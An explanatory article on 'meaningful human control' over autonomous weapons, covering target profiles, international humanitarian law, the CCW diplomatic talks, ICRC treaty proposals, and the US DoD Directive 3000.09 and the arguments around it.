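# Meaningful human control over weapons systems: design, oversight and supply-chain auditing

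## What autonomous weapons are and how "meaningful human control" entered the debate

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for weapons that can find and strike targets without a person operating them. Its supporters say that people must understand such a weapon well enough, and have enough control over its use, to be legally and morally responsible for what it does. Most governments accept that people should keep some control over the use of force, but they disagree about how much is enough, when people must exercise it, and whether a new treaty is needed to require it. As armed forces build artificial intelligence into targeting, the debate has expanded to include the data, chips and software inside the weapons.

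### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, identifies, selects and engages (applies force to) targets without a person operating it in those tasks. Diplomats call these tasks the critical functions, and autonomy in other functions does not make a weapon autonomous. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) uses this definition. It is a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that acts as guardian of the laws of war. The definition excludes missiles that only navigate for themselves or lock on to a target their crew has already picked. It also excludes decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for a person to approve. A weapon can meet the definition without using artificial intelligence. A landmine does, because the soldier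 who lays it has no further control over who sets it off.

Every such weapon depends on a target profile, the pattern of sensor readings that triggers its use of force. Richard Moyes describes the mechanism in *Target profiles*, a 2019 discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for legal limits on weapons. Sensors gather data about the surroundings, and a computer, or something as simple as a spring, compares the data with the profile. If they match, the weapon applies force without anyone looking at the data first. Many landmines react to weight, certain torpedoes to sound, and some anti-armour weapons to the shape of a heat source.

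A profile only approximates the intended target. A common type of anti-personnel mine explodes under a weight of more than 10 kilograms, so children and goats can set it off as well as soldiers. Raising the threshold to 150 kilograms, as in Moyes's example of an anti-vehicle mine, spares most people on foot but not a farmer on a tractor. Designers can narrow a profile further, but the weapon will then miss some real targets. If they leave the profile broad, commanders have to set stricter limits on where and for how long they use the weapon.

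With an older weapon such as an artillery gun, the user decides where and when force will land. The user of an autonomous weapon chooses a general kind of target (the "what", in Moyes's terms) and the area and period in which the weapon may act, but not the exact target, time or place. Neil Davison writes for the ICRC in *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* that the vehicle or the victim triggers the strike, not the user. Armed forces have practical reasons to accept that uncertainty. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) point out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that such weapons can react faster than people and keep working without a communications link.

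### A drone, a ship's gun and a loitering munition

The Reaper, an armed drone that British forces flew over Afghanistan, has nobody on board, but it is not an autonomous weapon because its crew identifies the target from a distance and its pilot releases the weapon. Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013) reproduces a 2012 statement in which the British government told Parliament that every use of the drone's weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. By October 2012, crews had released 293 Hellfire missiles and 52 laser-guided bombs.

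Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, such as the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Because a missile leaves a sailor little time to aim, the crew can switch the gun to an automatic mode, in which the radar track of an approaching object triggers it to fire. In that mode the gun is an autonomous weapon. It has caused far less alarm than landmines, largely because enemy missiles are always military objects, few civilians are usually near a warship at sea, and an operator watches the system and can cancel an engagement.

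A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it has a target to dive into. In some models, an operator watches a video feed and picks the target. Others search for targets on their own, including versions built to destroy military radars, tanks and armoured vehicles. If a commander sends one of these autonomous models to search twenty square kilometres of farmland for an hour, looking for the heat of vehicle engines, the commander cannot say which vehicle it will hit, or on which road. Civilian lorries also give off engine heat, so the munition could hit one of them.

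The munition and the ship's gun work by the same mechanism. They differ in how many things nearby could match the target profile, and in how long and over how wide an area the weapon is active. Moyes wrote in a 2016 background paper for Article 36 that, in equally complex surroundings, a weapon that operates independently over a larger area and for longer is less predictable and so under less human control. According to the ICRC, armed forces generally use autonomous weapons against objects such as missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees militaries and manufacturers moving towards offensive loitering munitions, swarms and a broader range of targets, which would remove the conditions that have made the ship's gun tolerable.

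### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers often sort weapons by a person's place in the "loop", the cycle of sensing, selecting and firing. A weapon with a person *in the loop*, such as the Reaper, fires only after someone has approved the target. A weapon with a person *on the loop*, such as the supervised ship's gun, fires by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With people *out of the loop*, nobody can step in after activation, as with a loitering munition that searches without a data link.

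These labels describe little beyond the person's position relative to the loop. Someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates a target, with no real awareness of what is there, is in the loop, but Moyes used this case in 2016 as an example of what does not count as human control. A supervisor on the loop may have several minutes to stop an attack or less than a second. A commander might launch a munition with no data link into a stretch of open sea, where it will operate for ten minutes, knowing that the only vessel there is an enemy warship. That commander is out of the loop but has a better idea of what will happen than an operator who approves a long queue of targets from one-line descriptions.

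### Three rules of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any other weapon. Three of its rules come up often, and one example can illustrate all three. Suppose enemy troops have taken over some civilian lorries to reach the front, and a commander is considering using a loitering munition against them.

- **Distinction:** attackers may direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilians (unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting) or civilian objects, so a lorry is a lawful target while it carries troops and ceases to be one when it goes back to carrying vegetables.
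- **Proportionality:** attackers must not launch an attack if they can expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage, so even a lorry full of soldiers may be off limits while it is passing through a crowded market.
- **Precautions in attack:** those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, keep civilian harm to a minimum and call the attack off if it turns out to be unlawful, so the commander has to check who is using the lorries and stop if refugees have taken to the same road.

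A pilot can apply these rules to a lorry in view, but the commander with the loitering munition has to apply them before launch, to lorries nobody has yet seen. The ICRC (2026) concludes that commanders must assess in advance whether every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks users can do this only under tight limits on targets, time and place.

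Whether the law also reserves these assessments for people is disputed. Boulanin and colleagues found that IHL does not specify in general what type and degree of human involvement it requires. On one reading, it regulates effects, so an armed force may combine people and machines in any way that produces lawful results. On the other, people must make the evaluations behind an attack themselves, however well a machine might perform. Much of the diplomatic argument stems from this disagreement.

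### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that prohibits or restricts particular kinds of weapon through separate protocols. One protocol gave campaigners a precedent by banning blinding lasers in 1995, before anyone had acquired or used them (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, 2016). The convention's 128 states parties hold a review conference every five years.

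Informal meetings on autonomous weapons began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in 2014. By late 2017, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) had taken over the work. Despite its name, the group is open to every state party. It drafts texts and makes recommendations for the parties to the convention to decide on.

Both work by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. At the review conference of November 2026, the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked the opening of treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The parties instead gave the GGE two more years, 2027 and 2028, to work out an instrument, and put off deciding whether it will be legally binding.

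Consensus also favours wording that states can read in different ways. On 4 September 2026 the GGE adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that operate together and can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by an operator. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari doubts that this settles what belongs to the weapon. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, the parts involved may change from one strike to the next. Even a radar that merely could feed data into an attack might count as a component. It might then need the legal review that Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires of the protocol's parties before they use a new weapon.

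The word "lethal" is also awkward. Boulanin and colleagues leave it out because they argue that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it rather than on its design.

### Where the phrase came from

The organisation Article 36, named after that provision on legal reviews, called for a ban on fully autonomous armed robots in March 2012. In April 2013 it published the paper that asked for "meaningful human control over individual attacks". The paper was a reply to the British government. A defence minister had just told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had written in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on the basis of its own sensors. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided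 the controlling system could be shown to assess IHL principles properly.

Article 36 saw that the two statements were compatible if "human control" was defined loosely enough. Nobody was proposing a weapon without any human-set parameters, so a promise of human control alone would rule nothing out. The organisation therefore added the word "meaningful". It also called for control over individual attacks, so that a person could not authorise a long series of them at the outset and leave the machine to carry them out.

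In May 2013, the special rapporteur Christof Heyns told the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva that people should "in one way or another retain meaningful control over weapons of war". IBTimes UK reported in *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* that Britain alone among 26 nations maintained that existing law was sufficient. Some states later adopted the phrase at the CCW, and the artificial intelligence researchers who signed a 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons also used it.

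Critics complained that "meaningful" was vague. Moyes replied in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until states had worked out what control has to consist of, and he offered a list of key elements for that task. He preferred "meaningful" because it was general and suggested human meaning more than an administrative procedure. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) calls the term a "placeholder", used to recognize that some human control is necessary while leaving its parameters for later.

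This openness probably helped the phrase spread, since a government could endorse it without giving up any particular weapon. It also let people use the same words for different things. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Heather Roff wrote with Moyes, listed some of the open questions, including whether people were supposed to control the technology or the wider situation in which they use it, and how much of that control engineers could program into a machine.

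There are three broad views on those questions. Some want a treaty that binds states to keep meaningful human control over each attack. Others argue that IHL already governs these weapons, and that what matters is the judgement of the people who use them, backed by each state's legal reviews. A third group, many of them engineers and philosophers, treats control as a property of the whole system of people and machines, which designers, trainers and commanders have to build in long before an attack.

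## The case for a treaty rule on human control over each attack

*Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), by the coalition Stop Killer Robots, stresses the period after activation, when an autonomous weapon needs no further approval to apply force. If people are to control the attack, they must do so mostly before activation. Supporters of a treaty therefore want binding rules on what commanders must know and decide by then, and on how long and how far the weapon may operate afterwards.

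The treaty could be short. Article 36's *Considerations on the development of an international legal instrument on autonomous weapons* (2024) proposes three duties for users: to understand the system, including what would trigger it; to evaluate the place where they intend to use it; and to limit the area and duration of its operation enough to apply the law meaningfully. States would ban any system that people cannot use in this way, and any system that targets people directly. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) calls for the same two bans, and treats the choice between "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgment and control" as secondary. The ICRC starts from IHL and reaches similar rules.

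### Why the unit is a single attack

Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary and addresses its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Moyes, writing for Article 36 in 2016, inferred that the law calls for human judgement at every attack. On this reading, a machine may not move from one attack to the next unless a person has made a fresh legal judgement and has some means of acting on it.

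An attack can include several strikes on several objects, but Moyes argued that it must have some boundary in space, time or purpose. Otherwise, commanders could judge a whole campaign lawful based on its broad expected results, even if some actions within it broke the law.

Autonomous weapons make that boundary easier to stretch. Moyes used the example of a group of fighting vehicles. If they are all in a fairly small area that the commander knows well, it may be reasonable to treat the strikes on them as one attack. If they are scattered across a much larger area, the commander knows less about each vehicle's surroundings and, at some point that existing law does not define, knows too little to make a legal assessment.

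Long duration has the same effect. Suppose crews would once have fired forty missiles at forty vehicles over a week, deciding before each shot. With munitions that can lie in wait for a week, one officer could make a single decision on Monday that covers all forty strikes, including one on Saturday, when refugees may be using the road. The officer's army could call this one attack. Article 36 worries that if armies did this often, the legal meaning of "attack" would gradually expand. It also doubts that national legal reviews could prevent this, because the reviewers' tests depend on what counts as an attack.

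The ICRC takes a stricter view. It counts each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a person or object as a separate attack, and treats them all as beginning when the weapon is activated. On this reading, the officer launched forty attacks on Monday and had to be satisfied that every one would be lawful. The ICRC cites as a precedent the CCW's amended protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment a soldier lays the mine. It acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins and what it includes. It also accepts that commanders may weigh related strikes together when they assess military advantage, such as strikes on several radars in one air-defence system, provided that the larger attack is a finite event with defined limits.

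Further support comes from the law of state responsibility. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) cites Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The United States had financed, trained and equipped the rebels, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the country would be responsible for their violations only if it had "effective control" of the operations in which they committed them. In 2007 the court confirmed that a state must have had this control over each operation, not just over the group's actions in general. These judgments concern a state's responsibility for other people's conduct, so they are only an analogy for weapons, but they show that judges can apply a test of control to specific operations.

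### What the four elements ask of a commander

Article 36's list of key elements has four parts. A commander might want to stop six enemy armoured vehicles crossing farmland near a village, and might have loitering munitions that search for vehicles by themselves.

The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. It should respond to given conditions in expected ways, seldom fail, fail without causing the harm its users want to avoid, and be understandable to those users. A commander cannot redesign a munition just before an attack, but can refuse to launch it if nobody knows whether a tractor would set it off or what it does when it runs low on fuel without finding a target. Engineers disagree about how far testing can answer such questions, especially for software that learns from data.

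The commander also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. The outcome includes what the commander wants to avoid, in this case damage to the village. On the technology, the commander must know which objects match the target profile and what the warhead will do to their surroundings, since a large explosive charge throws fragments much further than a projectile designed to pierce a single vehicle. The context includes the civilians who live, work and travel in the area. Different people may collect this information, but Moyes insisted that it must be combined at some point for an informed judgement. For example, an intelligence officer may know that the harvest has begun, and a technician may know that a combine harvester fits the target profile, but somebody must know both facts before the launch.

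Human judgement and action have to be timely, because information goes out of date. A commander can learn little from a photograph taken at dawn about who is on the road at noon. The commander has to launch while the information is still good, and then either limit how long the munitions stay active or keep some way of stopping them. Civilians might enter the area, and the commander's own aims can change. If friendly troops take a village at ten o'clock, the commander may no longer want anything to explode nearby at eleven.

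Accountability, the last element, covers more people than the commander. Moyes included the wider system that produces and maintains the weapon and supplies the information. Investigators would probably start with the decision to activate the munitions and work outwards, because the fault might lie in a defective sensor or an outdated map. The commander would be wise to record what the staff knew at the time and why they thought it was enough.

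All four elements contribute to the overall level of control, and each has to be "sufficient". Moyes did not say how much is sufficient, so the complaint about vagueness is still partly justified. A commander with two-hour-old photographs, for example, could not tell from Moyes's list whether to launch. Article 36 replies that states should agree on the general rules first and then test particular technologies against them.

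The general rules are easy to apply to some existing weapons. Article 36 thinks missile defences such as Israel's Iron Dome would remain lawful under its proposed treaty, because their operators understand what triggers them, can control where and for how long they operate, and use them against weapons rather than people. These systems would still be subject to the treaty's duties. Keeping them lawful matters politically, because some states have kept the word "lethal" in the discussions partly to protect them.

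### Law, dignity and responsibility

Supporters of the rule have three arguments for it, which rest on different premises.

The legal argument is that a target profile cannot capture the circumstances that make an attack lawful. Soldiers may attack a civilian who steals rifles from an army base to help the enemy, for as long as this direct participation in hostilities lasts, but stealing the rifles to sell for personal gain does not make a civilian a lawful target. A camera could record the same scene in both cases. The ICRC, which gives this example, finds the same difficulty with surrender. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands can look much the same in sensor data as one about to shoulder a weapon. Even a white flag is ambiguous, because states including Belgium and France take it as a sign of surrender, while Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate.

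This argument assumes that machines cannot make such assessments well enough, and that could change as machines improve. Moyes avoided this assumption by quoting the jurist Marco Sassòli, who told an ICRC meeting in 2014 that "only human beings are addressees of international humanitarian law". On this view, a commander who leaves the legal assessment to a program has abandoned a duty, however good the program is. Moyes's argument therefore depends on a reading of IHL that other lawyers reject.

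The argument from dignity concerns the person whom the weapon hits, even if that person is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a life or the significance of its loss, and that people lose their inherent dignity if a machine determines whether they die. Soldiers often feel the weight of killing, and empathy may lead them to hold their fire. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), by Maya Brehm, adds that people who decide on an attack can choose not to attack someone who fits the description of a lawful target. If they commit to a target profile in advance, they give up that choice before they know who will match it. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog traces such reasoning to Kant's principle that people must never be treated as mere objects.

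The dignity argument assumes that a killing can wrong someone because of how it came about, even if it was lawful and accurate. Its supporters also have to show that killing with autonomous weapons does this kind of wrong in a way that killing with other weapons does not. Sharkey (2018) accepts that autonomous weapons offend against human dignity in several ways, but finds that other weapons do too and that "dignity" has several meanings. Sharkey advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Leonard Kahn, in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, objects that opponents have not agreed on a feature that all autonomous weapons share, no other weapon has, and always conflicts with dignity.

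Artillery poses a problem for the dignity argument, because a gunner who shells a trench does not consider the soldiers in it one by one. Supporters could reply that the gunner at least chose this trench at this moment, but then the wrong becomes a matter of degree, depending on how closely somebody considered the victims. An autonomous weapon aimed at tanks raises a similar problem, because it will usually kill the crew. If dignity rules out killing people by sensor profile, it is not obvious why it would allow this when they are inside a tank.

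Without a treaty rule, nobody might be held accountable for an unlawful strike. Human Rights Watch and IHRC point out that no court can punish or deter a machine. They argue that a commander without meaningful control would escape direct liability because the weapon operated independently, and would usually escape command responsibility too. Command responsibility applies to superiors who fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, and a commander could do neither with a machine. A legal duty of control would close this gap because courts could convict a commander for using a weapon without the required control, even if the weapon did nothing unlawful.

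The argument that autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap works only if launching the weapon does not by itself make the commander responsible for what follows. Lawyers disagree about that. The ICRC's position leaves less room for a gap, because it holds that a person always decides to launch and remains accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. If courts agreed, the hardest cases would be strikes that the commander could not reasonably have foreseen.

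### What the ICRC would ban and restrict

The ICRC has called for new treaty rules since 2021. Al-Monitor (2026) quotes the ICRC's representative, Gisel, as saying that bans are essential for weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict and for weapons that target human beings. The ICRC does not want to prohibit all autonomous weapons.

The ban on unpredictable weapons would apply if users could not understand, predict and explain how a weapon functions and what it will do, whether because of its design or the circumstances. The ICRC compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". Its examples are some swarms, and weapons with machine-learning software, especially if their functioning can change after activation. It argues that such weapons are probably unlawful already, because nobody can direct them at a specific military objective or limit their effects. For this category,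 a treaty would therefore mostly make an existing rule explicit.

The ban on anti-personnel systems would go further than existing law. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording that would cover any system "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any system whose target profile represents people in some other way. The quoted phrase comes from the rules on landmines. In 1997 most states banned mines that their victims set off, but not mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch and IHRC take this as evidence that states decided which mines to accept based on human control.

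The history of mines also helps explain why the ICRC does not think restrictions are enough for anti-personnel autonomous weapons. States agreed restrictions on landmines in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, with requirements for fencing, monitoring and time limits. A year later, most of them concluded that these restrictions would not protect civilians from anti-personnel mines and chose a ban. By then they had extensive evidence of the harm. The ICRC wants states to ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons before such evidence exists, as they did with blinding lasers, because armed forces find it harder to give up a weapon their adversaries already have.

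States would have to restrict all other autonomous weapons to targets that are "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. The law also recognises objects that become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. A hill may qualify because of where it is, a bridge because enemy forces are about to cross it, and a hotel because troops are staying there. Like the lorries that enemy troops had taken over, such objects can soon lose that status. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries military personnel only for a while. The bus may be a lawful target when someone activates the weapon, but the weapon may strike after the soldiers have got off, since the bus still looks the same to its sensors. A warship does not change status in this way, and its signature is easier to tell from that of civilian vessels.

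This restriction would prevent armed forces from using autonomous weapons for some otherwise lawful attacks. Armies move soldiers and ammunition in ordinary lorries, for example, and under the ICRC's rule no autonomous weapon could be used against those lorries, even when all of them were lawful targets. The ICRC would also limit the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and would allow use only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time. Where this is not feasible, the weapon would need a mechanism to destroy or neutralise itself.

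The ICRC argues that these limits mostly match what armed forces already do. That argument is becoming a weaker basis for a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are now reaching the battlefield, for example in Ukraine. The coalition also complains that diplomats have focused so much on legal compliance that they may lose sight of why human control matters in itself. Both the coalition and Human Rights Watch want negotiators to ban anti-personnel systems. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement for Human Rights Watch, Bonnie Docherty told states in September that they could adopt the existing draft first and leave this ban to treaty negotiations. The ICRC (2026) regretted that the November conference did not agree to open those negotiations.

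A ban on anti-personnel systems would not satisfy everyone in the movement. A German army position paper suggested in October 2019 that banning certain lethal anti-personnel systems would be enough. Brehm replied that many of the same objections apply to weapons aimed at objects, which can also kill people inside or near the target. Article 36 therefore wants the general duties of control as well as the ban.

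### Could a machine be more discriminate than a soldier?

A ban on targeting people would apply no matter how accurate the weapon was. Suppose an army developed a small armed drone that recognised rifles, bandages and raised hands more reliably than a frightened conscript at night. The ban would oblige the army to send the conscript instead, and more civilians and surrendering soldiers might die. Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar, challenges the thinking behind such a ban in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). He disputes critiques that rest on the weapons not being human, including the claim that machines will never comply with IHL because they lack human understanding and compassion.

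The ICRC doubts that the drone would do so well in real combat. A person's legal status can change within seconds, for example when a wounded soldier loses consciousness, and people show that they are defenceless in too many ways for a general profile to cover. An army using a swarm that could not recognise these signs might kill every wounded soldier in the area and so break the rule against fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. These are serious grounds for caution, but they depend on a forecast about sensors and software. In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, Rosert and Sauer warn campaigners that if the objection to the weapons is that they cannot tell civilians from combatants, the weapons become acceptable once people believe that they can. Rosert and Sauer would put human dignity first instead.

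Brehm is suspicious of all arguments from future technology, because they treat moral and legal judgement as a kind of computation. She also considers the more practical proposal of clearing everyone out of an area before using the weapon there. This would reduce mistakes at first, but armies might come to expect anyone still in the area to prove that they were not a target, even though the law presumes that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. People too old or ill to leave would be the most exposed.

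Heyns (2017) answers the strongest form of the objection, arguing that even if fully autonomous weapons clearly surpassed human targeting and could save many lives, the rights to life and dignity would still rule them out. No improvement in technology can undermine this reply, but it means accepting deaths that the weapons would have prevented. Someone who judges weapons only by how many people they wrongly kill will reject it, while someone who thinks people have a right not to die by an automatic process may accept it but still has to answer the objections about artillery and tank crews.

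The example of the conscript leaves out an option that the ban would allow. The ban would cover a drone that selects and attacks people by itself, but not the recognition software inside it. An army could use that software to warn a soldier that someone is wounded or surrendering, and leave the decision to fire to the soldier. To show that the ban would lead to more deaths, its opponents would have to show that the drone performs better alone than a soldier does with the same sensors and warnings. They are most likely to succeed where the enemy has jammed the radio link, or where events move too fast for the soldier to respond.

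The ICRC also considers risks beyond use by the army that first acquires the weapon. States could use anti-personnel systems in policing, where human rights law permits force only when it is absolutely necessary, and armed groups or criminals could obtain and modify them. A more accurate weapon would not remove that danger, because someone could use the same accuracy to target members of a particular group. The dispute has continued since the conference. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 3 December 2026) calls on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

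## The case for human judgement under existing law

Several military powers reject both the proposed bans and any general rule on how closely people must control an attack. They argue that IHL already binds everyone who plans or decides on an attack, whatever the weapon, so a commander who cannot tell whether an autonomous weapon would comply is not allowed to use it. The human involvement this requires depends on the weapon and the mission. A ship's crew on the open sea can leave its gun in automatic mode, while an officer attacking a town may have to approve each target. On this view, a treaty fixing one level of control would be too strict for the ship or too lax for the town.

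Russia's delegate defended this position in September 2026 at a preparatory meeting for the review conference. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the delegate said that IHL fully applies to weapons that use artificial intelligence, and saw no convincing argument for further restrictions or bans. The delegate called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to choose its "specific forms and methods". Austria warned the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. If each state chooses its own form of control, other states have no agreed standard for judging that control inadequate.

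Israel and India also oppose new binding rules. Israel has long told the GGE that existing law is adequate, and that a weapon's capabilities should suit the complexity of the place where it will operate. India has called a binding treaty premature. In December 2023, India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, and Israel abstained.

### How the American directive works

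The United States has worked out this approach in the most detail. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to every part of the Department of Defense and was last updated in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in November 2012. It aimed to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements". The causes officials had in mind, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, ranged from human error and faulty code to enemy infiltration of the supply chain.

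If a manufacturer offers the army a loitering munition for use against armoured vehicles, officials must first classify it. The weapon is semi-autonomous if an operator picks each vehicle and the munition only homes in on it. It is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator can watch and override it. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber capabilities. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update, said that other policies govern cyber systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

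The design must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Arms Control Association calls the directive's overarching principle. Trained operators must also be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's state, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The munition must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator.

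Next, engineers verify the hardware and software, and testers then try the munition in realistic conditions against an opponent who adapts and uses countermeasures. If the manufacturer later changes the software, they have to test it again.

An autonomous munition also needs approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. They check, among other things, that the design and testing requirements have been met and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

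Some weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, such as the version of the munition that homes in on a vehicle an operator has picked
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target objects rather than people
- supervised autonomous weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, again only against objects
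- autonomous systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming them

A ship's close-in gun is exempt from the senior review, but a munition that searches for and attacks vehicles on its own is not. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

Once a weapon is fielded, responsibility passes to the people who use it. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), from the department's own news service, notes that commanders and operators must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

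### An overdue revision

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which attributes the slow adoption of AI to earlier administrations' bureaucracy. The memorandum also requires military AI to be controllable, meaning that people can monitor what a system does and take corrective action.

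A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the department would reduce the risks of a rapid rewrite if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to have come out by early December, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. It is unclear whether any weapon has received a waiver.

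Congress may write part of the directive into law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June. The bill would require the department to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment" and to design and use weapons so that commanders and operators keep ultimate responsibility for the use of force. A president could not remove these duties by rewriting the directive. The department would also have to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the bill does not describe what the required judgement would involve.

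### Speed, lost links and precision

Supporters of flexible rules point to situations in which close human control would be impossible or would lead to deaths. Missile defence is the clearest example. If a missile comes over the horizon 20 kilometres away at 700 metres a second, it will hit a ship in less than half a minute. If ten arrive together, the crew has about three seconds for each. A rule that required a sailor to approve every shot would leave the ship undefended.

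Most supporters of a treaty accept this and would keep missile defences lawful. The argument is weaker for attacks, because the attacker can often choose the moment. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that speed matters there too, since armies gain an advantage by deciding faster than their enemies, and direct human control removes that advantage. But an army that speeds up an attack for this reason is choosing to leave its people less time to think. Devitt (2023) points out in *Meaningful Human Command* that soldiers can practise quick reactions but cannot speed up careful deliberation in the same way.

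Lost communications affect attacks as much as defence. In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describe the link to an operator as the main weakness of today's drones. If jamming, terrain or distance breaks the link, most drones crash or drift off course. In Ukraine, it also typically takes three to six people to hit a target with one first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its camera. An army with drones that can finish a mission alone could keep fighting under jamming and send out many more drones.

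This is a good argument against requiring constant live supervision, but it does not show that a weapon without a link should be allowed to search a wide area for a long time. Even the ICRC's proposed limits allow for a self-destruct mechanism when nobody can supervise the weapon. A commander who expects jamming could also send the munition to a smaller area for a shorter time.

The third argument is that autonomous weapons may spare civilians. Russia told the September meeting that these weapons could reduce the harmful effects of an attack, and the White House expects AI to make operations more precise. One plausible reason is that a weapon that hits its target precisely can carry a smaller warhead. Another is that a machine has no life of its own to protect, so it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier might shoot.

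But a weapon that hits its target precisely may still have chosen the wrong one. Devitt gives the example of a ground robot whose software is 95 per cent confident that it has detected an enemy truck. In good light, with objects like those in its training data, that confidence may be justified. In fog, the software may classify every vehicle as a truck, and an enemy could fool it with cardboard cut-outs of wheels. Semi-autonomous weapons, whose targets a person chooses, can also have the homing accuracy that permits a smaller warhead. Supporters would again have to show that the machine chooses targets better than a person with the same sensors, and neither Russia nor the White House offered evidence of this.

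### Command instead of control

People who cannot supervise a weapon during an attack may still be able to set limits on it beforehand. Two papers call this "meaningful human command", although they mean different things by the term.

Kate Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, points out that some machines act too fast for people to follow, while others, such as a submarine drone crossing the deep ocean, do so little for so long that nobody can keep paying attention. Devitt proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would set out what an autonomous system may do while nobody can intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to set out which treatments they would accept if they could no longer decide for themselves.

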